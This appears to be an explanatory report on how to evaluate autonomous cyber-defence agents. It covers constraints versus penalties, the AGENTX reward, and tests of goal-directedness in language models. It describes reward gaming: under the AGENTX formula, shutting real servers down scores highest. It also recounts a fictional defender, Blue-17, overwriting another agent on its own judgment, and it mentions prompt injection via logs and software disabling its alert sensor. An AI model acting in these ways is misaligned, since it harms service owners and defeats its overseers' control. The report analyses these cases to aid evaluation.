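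The report adds that it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that requests to the command centre are generally fruitless and stop making them. This is a good reason to find out where a constraint is stored. If the habit of asking is part of what the agent learns, experience can gradually weaken it. If separate code prevents every deletion until the agent has sent the request and the waiting time has passed, learning can't remove the constraint unless the agent can also edit that code.

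Researchers disagree about how much to limit such agents. According to the workshop report, some want developers to build in boundaries from the start. Others would leave learning unconstrained until developers have run enough simulations, so that the agents can find solutions people would not have thought of. The report treats restriction as the first design decision to consider, but notes that a restricted agent may be unable to do its job.

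The alternative is to give the agent a code of conduct and let it guide itself. The report's hypothetical example is an agent designed to follow the Geneva Convention, whose sensors for identifying humans might malfunction or be sabotaged. The agent could then violate the Convention while its own records showed that it had complied. The same weakness affects any constraint that the software has to apply using its own perceptions, including most rules of engagement.

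### Limits and costs in a decision problem

A designer can also express a constraint as a number. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to do this is a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

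subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to k

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, and r is the reward. There are k kinds of cost, such as hours of outage or money spent; cᵢ is the cost of kind i and dᵢ is its limit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. E is the average over all chance outcomes when the software follows π. The software should earn as much reward as it can on average while keeping each cost within its limit on average.

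A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and let the software maximise r − λc, where the weight λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The two methods can produce the same behaviour at first but different behaviour when circumstances change. In the following example, a defender has three possible policies and earns one point for each attack it stops. The figures are invented and ignore discounting.

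| Policy | Attacks stopped per month | Hours of outage per month | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score if each attack stopped is worth 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and report | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Isolate a machine on strong evidence | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Isolate a machine on any alert | 9 | 12 | 3 | 21 |

With a limit of four hours of outage, the best single policy is to isolate machines on strong evidence. A penalty of half a point per hour of outage leads to the same choice. But if the owner later decides that stopping an attack is worth three points, the policy with twelve hours of outage scores highest despite the penalty, while the four-hour limit would still exclude it. An evaluator who reads that a product "takes disruption into account" should find out whether the vendor means a limit or a penalty.

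The limit applies to an average, so the defender can exceed it in a single month. Suppose the defender isolates machines on any alert in one month out of nine and on strong evidence in the other eight. It stops slightly more attacks than before, and the average outage is (8 × 3 + 12) / 9 = 4 hours, exactly on the limit, but one month has twelve hours of outages. An owner who can't accept that in any month needs a different constraint, such as a rule that removes the isolating action from the list once the month's outages reach four hours.

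### AGENTX and its reward

The workshop report contains a small example design in which we can look for all of this. Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell proposed AGENTX as the autonomous cyber defence equivalent of "Hello, world", the program that programmers often write first when learning a language. AGENTX works in a cloud service whose database, application and web servers are all virtual machines. Its mission is to deceive attackers and draw them away from the real servers by managing decoy servers, called honeypots.

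AGENTX receives intrusion alerts, log files, information about changes to critical files, and measurements of system load. It can start and stop honeypots, put dummy files and applications on servers, quarantine files, and call other agents or people for help. As an option, it can also start and stop the real servers. It learns from this reward:

R = a × (H / S) + b × (ΔN / N) + c × (J / F)

H is the number of attacks on the honeypots, and S is the number of attacks on the real servers that the intrusion detectors register. N is the amount of computing resources available at the time. ΔN is the change an action makes to N, negative if it uses resources and positive if it frees them. J is the number of justified calls for help, which responded to actual attacks, and F is the number of false ones. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each part, and the designers would tune them beforehand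 or early in learning.

In an invented example, all three weights are 1. The honeypots receive 30 attacks and the real servers 10. AGENTX uses 20 of 100 available units of resources and makes four justified and two false calls for help. Then R = 30/10 − 20/100 + 4/2 = 3 − 0.2 + 2 = 4.8. The table shows how the reward changes when one thing changes and the calls for help stay the same.

| What happens | H | S | ΔN | R |
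|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 10 | −20 | 4.8 |
| The honeypots attract twice as many attacks | 60 | 10 | −20 | 7.8 |
| Attackers attempt half as many attacks on the real servers | 30 | 5 | −20 | 7.8 |
| The intrusion detectors miss half the attacks on the real servers | 30 | 5 | −20 | 7.8 |
| AGENTX shuts down most of the real servers | 30 | 2 | +20 | 17.2 |

The mission was to draw attacks away from the real servers, but the reward measures this only loosely. Three very different months can produce the same reward of 7.8. In the first, the real servers are safer. In the second, attackers hit the real servers as often as before, and the extra decoy traffic may come from automated scans that never threatened those servers. In the third, the only change is that the detectors got worse.

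The last row is worse. Shutting down real servers improves two parts of the reward, because it lowers S and frees resources, and no part measures whether customers can still use the service. Nothing in the proposal suggests that its designers wanted this. An owner can prevent it because stopping real servers is an optional action, and leaving it off the list adds a constraint that the reward lacks.

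The penalty for using resources also gives weak protection. Using everything available lowers AGENTX's score by only b, which is 1 in this example. If it used all 100 units to bring in 60 decoy attacks, R would be 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, well above the original 4.8. The weight b would have to exceed 3.75 before the choice that used fewer resources scored higher. Because N is the amount available at that moment, the penalty for an action also varies. Using 20 units subtracts 0.2 when 100 are free but 0.8 when only 25 are. The designers intended this, so that AGENTX would use resources more freely on a quiet system and more sparingly on a busy one.

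The formula fails when AGENTX does best, because it divides by zero if AGENTX makes no false calls (F = 0) or if no attack reaches a real server (S = 0). One could replace H/S with H/(H + S), the share of all attacks that land on honeypots, which is defined as long as there is at least one attack. But doubling the attacks on honeypots would still raise this part from 0.75 to about 0.86 with no benefit to the real servers, so the gap between goal and mission would remain.

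Most of AGENTX's constraints are not part of its reward formula. It can take only the actions on its list. It handles only deception and relies on others for active defence measures. It works with a supply of ready-made honeypot images and dummy files, and some actions depend on small programs installed on each server. In the formula, only resource use and false calls reduce the reward, and neither has a fixed limit.

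Somebody also has to decide which calls were justified. The designers proposed a test network where they would generate all the ordinary traffic themselves, so any other traffic must come from an attacker. A real company can't be sure which traffic is ordinary, so its analysts would have to label the calls by hand or trust the same detectors that supply S.

### Assigned missions and goals of its own

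AGENTX got its mission from its designers, as Kott thinks a proper agent should. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to have its own agenda, but they let a designer supply it, so they differ from Kott mostly in wording. The workshop report combines the two ideas in one condition, that an autonomous agent has an agenda and one built for warfare is assigned a target.

Luck and d'Inverno make stricter distinctions, sorting everything into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has features and can be involved in actions. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, which may be someone else's. For example, a coffee cup on a table is an object, and it becomes a person's agent for storing coffee when they fill it. An agent doesn't need to perceive anything, so the term covers far more here than in most software definitions. An autonomous agent must also have motivations, which are desires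 or preferences that can generate new goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

They add motivations because goals passed from one agent to another must start with someone who generates them. A cup gets its goal from a drinker, and a program gets its goal from a programmer. They class ordinary programs as agents without autonomy because a program can serve goals but has no motivations from which to generate them.

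Their example of an autonomous machine makes this distinction look less firm. A factory robot has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it risks overheating. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that its goals "are not imposed". Yet they define the robot's achievement in terms of fitting tyres on a production line, which the factory presumably chose. Giving the robot a motivation looks much like assigning it a mission in broader terms. Luck and d'Inverno also leave open exactly how motivations generate goals, which makes it hard to look for the difference in a real program.

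The robot can clearly set itself an intermediate goal that nobody requested at that moment. This ability is worth checking for, and software can have it without being the original source of its purpose. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) offers a better vocabulary for it. The paper treats autonomy as a relation, so one must always say from what or from whom an agent is autonomous, whereas Luck and d'Inverno hold that a thing either has autonomy or lacks it. It also distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns which goals to have. A defender with an assigned mission can have a great deal of executive autonomy and very little motivational autonomy.

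Castelfranchi would have an agent keep control over its goals by adopting other agents' goals only when doing so serves its own. This would be odd in a security product, because a customer doesn't expect a defender to consider whether protecting the payroll server is in its own interest. But his concern about outside influence still matters in practice, because a defender built on a language model reads emails and log files, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. The evaluator should therefore list whose instructions may change the software's goals, and treat that list as one of the constraints.

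Adopting a goal also differs from carrying out a procedure that serves it. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post that summarises a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, explains that x has adopted y's goal if x wants y to achieve it as long as x believes that y wants it. The last condition suggests checking whether a program stops when its user no longer wants the goal. If the security team no longer needs the nightly scans, the scanner will keep running them until somebody deletes the schedule. A program that detected the change and stopped would come closer to having adopted the team's goal, at least in its behaviour.

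An assigned mission counts in favour of calling security software an agent under Kott's list and doesn't count against it under Franklin and Graesser's. Requiring the software to generate its own ultimate purpose would exclude nearly every defensive tool, and few owners would install one that did so. It is more informative to check how much the software works out for itself between receiving a mission and acting on it. AGENTX works out rather little, since it only learns when to use a short list of actions to raise a score that its designers defined.

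Blue-17 sets more of its own goals. Later in the scenario, a neighbouring agent, Blue-23, sends it a late reply with an invalid signature, and Blue-17 concludes that malware may have compromised its neighbour. It quarantines Blue-23 and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. Nobody had asked Blue-17 to restore another agent. It derived that goal from its mission of defending the network, and it acted on one invalid signature, which a forged or damaged message could also have produced. The more intermediate goals a defender can set for itself, the more its constraints have to cover actions that nobody listed in advance.

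## Testing whether the software pursues its goal

After writing down the software's supposed goal, the evaluator must find out whether the software pursues that goal or only serves it. For example, a firewall's list of blocked addresses helps keep attackers out, but if the attackers move to new addresses, the list goes on blocking the old ones until a person updates it. The person is therefore the one pursuing the goal.

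Something can serve a purpose for its user without pursuing a goal. To pursue a goal, its behaviour has to depend on what that behaviour achieves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock fits by accident, and it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Attempts to make this distinction precise usually start from the intentional stance, one of several ways Daniel Dennett described of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's construction. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People who play against a chess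 computer take this stance when they expect it to protect its queen, although they know nothing about its code. Dennett holds that the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while a "desire" to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to describe by its goal. Its mechanism may be a neural network with a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its play, even if the network only reacts to the current position.

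### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a mapping from inputs to actions, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it tries to achieve, allowing for some mistakes. An observer records what the system perceived and did. The observer then works out how probable those actions were under the device descriptions, taken together and weighted by their prior probability, and does the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

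P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions and M_d is their probability under the device descriptions.

They tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

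| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The gap of 6.85 for the direct route means the agent descriptions made that route about 940 times as probable. The slow route also counts as an agent's, so software doesn't have to be very good at reaching its goal to qualify as an agent.

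For the random walk, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, yet guessing each of the 100 moves blindly would have scored 138.63, better than either explanation. The percentage only compares the two explanations, so it can't show that both are bad. The results also depend on which goals the observer considered. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four, so the triangle that followed walls could hardly have been classed as an agent. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent descriptions scored 92.14 if the goal had to stay the same and 30.30 if it could change, against 64.49 for the device descriptions, so allowing the goal to change reversed the result.

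### A worked example with five alerts

Suppose a defender receives five alerts, and each time it either isolates the machine or leaves it connected. One explanation is that it is trying to stop malware from spreading, and this gives each action we observed a probability of 0.9. The other is a mechanism that chooses at random, which gives each action 0.5. The figures are invented. Over five alerts,

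- goal: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- random mechanism: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031

With equal priors, the probability that the defender is an agent is 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or about 95 per cent.

Suppose the manual contains a rule table under which a machine is isolated if the alert has a severity of 7 or more and is otherwise left alone. The table predicts all five actions with certainty, so their probability under it is 1. If we replace the random mechanism with this table and keep equal priors, the probability that the software is an agent falls to 0.590 / (0.590 + 1), about 37 per cent. If the table also predicts the next fifteen actions, and each still has a probability of 0.9 under the goal, the probability falls to 11 per cent.

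Anyone can write a table that fits five actions after seeing them, so we also need to count the tables that would not have fitted. With five different alerts and two possible actions for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tables, and only one fits. If the software uses one of these tables, and all were equally likely beforehand, the observed actions had a probability of 1/32, or 0.031. This equals their probability under the random mechanism, so the probability that the software is an agent returns to 95 per cent.

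| Mechanism compared with the goal | Probability of the five actions | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.031 | 95% |
| The rule table in the manual | 1 | 37% |
| 32 possible tables, all equally likely | 0.031 | 95% |

A rule table is therefore strong evidence that the software is not an agent only if the evaluator had reason to expect that table, or if it keeps predicting new actions. As a general solution, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions more weight in advance. A one-line rule about severity would then start out more probable than a long list of exceptions.

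Even if the table predicts the defender's actions perfectly, that doesn't show whether the defender itself pursues the goal. Whoever wrote the table may have chosen the threshold of 7 because it stops most malware, in which case the table serves that goal well. It helps to see what the defender does when isolating a machine no longer stops anything. This is why Kenton and colleagues criticise the calculation. It is based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

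### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

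0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will start choosing left.

For a piece of software, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a decision that the software makes and an outcome that it may be trying to bring about.
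2. Change how the decision affects the outcome, and give the software a fair chance to discover the change.
3. See whether its policy changes.
4. Remove every effect of the decision, and check that the policy no longer responds to changes like the one in step 2. If it still responds, it was changing for some other reason.

A similar experiment separates a system's final goal from the means it uses to reach it. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

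By this test the thermostat is not an agent, although it meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, and an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools. The thermostat registers 17 and turns the heater on. The room falls to 16, and the thermostat keeps the heater on for as long as it has power, because its rule is to heat below 20 degrees regardless of whether turning the heater on warms the room.

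The answer changes if the system includes the designer. A designer who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a thermostat that turned it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different world would produce a different policy. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

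If a buyer is judging only the installed product, adapting done by its designer, or by the vendor between releases, doesn't count. Software built on a language model with fixed weights can still adapt through the text in its context window. For example, a defender of this kind might find that its isolation command has left a machine connected, and block the machine's traffic at the network switch instead. An evaluator can create this situation on a test network by making the isolation command report success but do nothing. Several such changes are worth trying, including unusual ones, because the vendor may have scripted a fallback for the obvious failures.

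Scripted fallbacks also expose a difficulty with the definition. A thermostat with an extra rule to reverse the switch if the heater has been on for ten minutes and the room is colder would still work after the rewiring. One could say that its policy changed, or that it followed the same slightly longer policy throughout. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables describe the workings of the world and which are ordinary facts within it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another that is essentially the same. They accept that the result depends on the choice of variables. Their proof that the procedure works also assumes that agents respond to each change in the best possible way, which real software pursuing a goal clumsily might not do.

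### Measuring how much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal than if we guess at random. The evaluator starts with a utility function, U, and describes how a system pursuing U would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, this gives

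π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here π(d | s) is the probability of choosing action d in situation s, E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The evaluator finds the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour, averages the logarithms of the probabilities the formula gives to the system's actions at that β, and subtracts the same average for random choice.

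In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction of its moves gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum, 0.69. A defender that chose the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time would score 0.37. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and the number of actions available, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

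A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly, only in reverse. Likewise, the rewired thermostat now makes the worse choice every time in a cold room, so if we score each decision on closeness to 20 degrees, it gets the same 0.69 as when the heater worked. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the score that turns negative when a system does worse than chance, which is safer for judging products.

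They tested the measure on a simulated walker that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The walker's score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 when one step in ten was random to 0.008 when nine in ten were. Making the goal easier, by enlarging the target from one square to four, lowered the best possible walker's score from 37.8 to 18.9. When many different behaviours would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal. For the same reason, a month without malware on a network is very little evidence that its defender pursues that goal if there were no attacks.

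The score depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. For a defender, the utility function should describe the state of the network and leave out the defender's own commands. A low score may only mean that the evaluator measured the wrong outcome. The method also requires running different policies in the environment, which usually means using a simulator, and it may be too slow for large problems.

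### Experiments on language models

If a language model fails at a task, it may have been unable to do it or it may not have used the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it achieves 17. Then GD = 2/3. A weak model can score 1 by doing its best, even if its towers are poor.

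To estimate R_c, they tested each ability separately. In the tower task, a model could measure any block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. They first asked the model only to measure one block, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made the same errors and then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required dividing three to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, the model also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

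The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most of the others fell clearly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't, and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

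Conversation length did not fully explain the decline. Models often get worse as their context fills up, so the researchers checked for this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

If a model makes equally little effort on the separate tests and on the full task, R_c comes out too low and the model wrongly appears fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tests demand less commitment than long tasks, which is plausible but hard to guarantee. They also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt. The eight models are old, so the results are more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about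 current products.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, more closely. The model saw a map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose a best possible step 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, 7 squares by 7, and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Walls reduced its accuracy even more, from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

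Some of the grids come close to the experiment that Kenton and colleagues propose. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Most of its behaviour therefore changed when the effect of having a key changed, but three-quarters of its mistaken steps were towards the useless key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games that keys lead to progress.

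The researchers also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average were right on the reconstructed map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate internal map. This is suggestive, but some wrong steps would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and the model's steps as a whole fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's behaviour changed only if they altered all layers at once. They have not yet shown that the map the probe reconstructs guides the model's steps.

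*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason to run such experiments rather than just ask the model what it wants. It reports that the preferences researchers measure in language models often fail to work as incentives when the models act. The pattern was consistent across a range of recent models, though the newest were too expensive to include. Pursuing an assigned goal is also a different skill from choosing one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pick their own goals in a learning game. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly.

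### What behaviour cannot settle

Success in these tests doesn't show that software has intentions as people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring that a system has intentions because its behaviour invites people to describe it that way. A buyer can usually leave that question open. If security software keeps finding new ways to stop malware when the old ones fail, the buyer can predict its behaviour from its goal whether or not it has intentions.

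Several goals can fit the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that different combinations of beliefs and goals may lead to identical predictions, and that there may be no fact about which combination a system has. For example, security software that removes malware whenever it appears could be pursuing a clean network or a low number of alerts. Both goals would lead to the same behaviour until the software had the chance to switch off the sensor that produces the alerts. An evaluator who thinks of this can give it that chance on a test network, but there will always be other pairs of goals that nobody has thought to distinguish.

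Moving the software to a new environment adds uncertainty even after careful testing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on a world model and derives mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict its behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. A test network always differs somewhat from the buyer's, and two possible goals may lead to different actions because of those differences.

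A capable system could also behave well during a test because doing so serves some other goal, as Arghal and colleagues point out, and repeating the test would not reveal this. They see this possibility as a reason to study the model's internal workings too. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in internal states. Probing those states can help an evaluator choose between explanations of a failure, such as a bad map and a lack of effort, but evaluators can't yet use it to confirm which goal a product has.

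## Checking who starts the activity

Software can pursue a goal and still do nothing until somebody tells it to start, so the evaluator also has to find out what starts it. Kott holds that an agent should not rely on an external source to start its activity, and Wooldridge and Jennings also want an agent to take the initiative as well as react.

Taken literally, Kott's requirement would exclude every program, because a person or another program has to install and launch each one. Kott assumes that a human controller or an authorised process has installed AICA, so the requirement would exclude even AICA. AICA's later activity also has outside causes, because its planning begins when another component identifies a problem in the sensor data, usually one caused by malware.

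On a more workable reading, the evaluator can ask whether the software, once launched, decides for itself when to act. Software can meet this test even when an outside event, such as an attack, prompts its response. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article about protecting networked battlefield devices, quotes a definition that fits this reading, in which an autonomous software agent is a "self-activating, self-sufficient, and persistent computation".

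Blue-17, the fictional defender that asks its command centre for help, has all three properties. Once a human operator has installed it on a device and told it to defend that device, it watches network traffic and scans event logs, and nobody tells it when to look or respond (self-activating). When nobody answers its messages, it makes and carries out a plan alone (self-sufficient), and it keeps running between incidents (persistent). Other software may have only some of these properties. For example, a firewall can run for years but only apply fixed rules to arriving packets.

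### Five ways of starting

The table sets out a scale of initiation, from software that decides nothing about when to start to software that finds its own work.

| How the activity starts | Security example | What the software decides about starting |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody calls it | A malware scanner checks a file when the user clicks "scan" | Nothing |
| A schedule calls it | A vulnerability scanner runs at two every morning | Nothing |
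| An event sets it off | A playbook, which is a response procedure written in advance, isolates a machine when an alert matches its conditions | Only whether the event fits a fixed condition |
| It monitors under a standing goal | Blue-17 watches a device and judges whether anything there needs a response | Whether, when and how to act |
| It sets itself a new task | A defender notices an unprotected backup server and decides to surround it with decoys | Also which tasks to take on |

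One product can appear in several rows. Antivirus software, for example, may scan a file on request, scan the whole disk every night and check each file as it opens. Classifying each activity separately is therefore better than giving the product a single grade.

The hardest distinction is between responding to an event and monitoring under a standing goal, since both involve waiting for something to happen. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates them by how much the trigger determines. A trigger that produces a fixed response determines in advance whether, when and how the software acts, and Ferreira calls such behaviour triggered. If a timer only wakes the software to check the situation, the software still has to make all three decisions and what it does next can be proactive, so two products with identical timers can belong in different rows.

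In Ferreira's formal version, behaviour is proactive if it doesn't serve a current instruction and if

λ > ϑ

Here λ is how ready one of the software's standing commitments is to become action, and ϑ is the threshold set by the situation. The threshold generally rises with uncertainty, the risk of acting and how disruptive an interruption would be. It falls when the matter is urgent or waiting could do harm.

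Suppose, with invented figures, that a defender is committed to keeping the payroll server clean and that a weak sign of infection gives this commitment a readiness of 0.6. On payday, when a false alarm could delay everyone's wages, the threshold is 0.8 and the defender keeps watching. That night the threshold drops to 0.5, so the defender has to decide what to do. It might isolate the server, ask an administrator or choose to wait. Ferreira points out that attackers can exploit a changing threshold, because messages that exaggerate urgency can lower it.

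A playbook with separate rules for paydays and nights could behave the same way. Ferreira would not count it as weighing the situation if it only tested fixed conditions, but with enough conditions, the difference is hard to see from outside. The evaluator's best chance of telling the difference is to create situations that the vendor probably didn't write a rule for.

### Deciding not to act

Proactive software needs to be able to leave things alone. Staff would soon switch off a defender that investigated every failed login. Ferreira treats waiting, monitoring and deliberately doing nothing as behaviours the software can select, and distinguishes them from inactivity that occurs because nothing has reached the threshold. An outside observer can't tell the two apart unless the software records its evaluations.

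Designers can also decide beforehand that an agent should do nothing in some cases. The NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues describes an agent that tries several ways of reaching a decision, including using patterns it learned earlier, consulting a human operator and searching through possible moves. If they all fail, it enters a fail-safe state, which might mean taking no action, acting on weaker evidence or shutting itself down. The designers have to load this choice before they deploy the agent. An agent that does nothing for this reason is following a default, whereas one that leaves a suspicious file alone because it recognises an authorised security test has judged the situation.

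### Response goals and proactive goals

The workshop report divides a defender's work into response, proactive and social goals, the last of which concern cooperation with people and other agents. Response goals cover protection and recovery after the agent has detected something suspicious. Proactive goals cover what it should do without waiting for an attack:

- evaluate itself and apply updates
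- learn what normal activity looks like and search for unauthorised changes to files, network devices and application code
- help to manage decoys and "moving target" defences, which keep changing details such as network addresses so that an attacker's information goes out of date

This is a good checklist, but you can't tell from the name of a goal how the work starts. A program that changes network addresses every hour helps to prevent attacks, but a clock starts it. A program that changed them after judging that someone was mapping the network would show more initiative, even though it was also responding to something. Kott and colleagues also want the second kind of behaviour, since they ask for an agent that takes opportunities and doesn't simply respond to its environment.

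### Requests, timers and messages

Most language-model agents start work in response to a request. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent chooses which files to read, what to change and which tests to run. The request starts all of this work, even though the agent may take hundreds of steps the developer never mentioned. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) calls current language-model agents mostly reactive and notes that the usual benchmarks assume a developer has already defined the task.

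Software can still be proactive while carrying out a request. In one of Ferreira's examples, a user tells an assistant to send a report, and the assistant also mentions a scheduling conflict it has found. Mentioning the conflict is proactive because the user did not ask for it.

Agents that wake on a timer are harder to classify. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a language-model agent on one's own computer, has such a timer, called a heartbeat. In early 2026 many OpenClaw agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent with the Moltbook add-on fetched a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and followed it, checking the feed and perhaps posting. No user had to ask for any particular post, but the instructions came from the site and told agents to "be the friend who shows up". The agent decided whether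 to post and what to write, but the timer and the file determined when it checked the site and what it considered doing.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from timing alone which agents were following their heartbeat and which had a person prompting them. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals scores 0. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

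After a 44-hour shutdown of the site, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners, although it doesn't show that the owners prompted particular posts.

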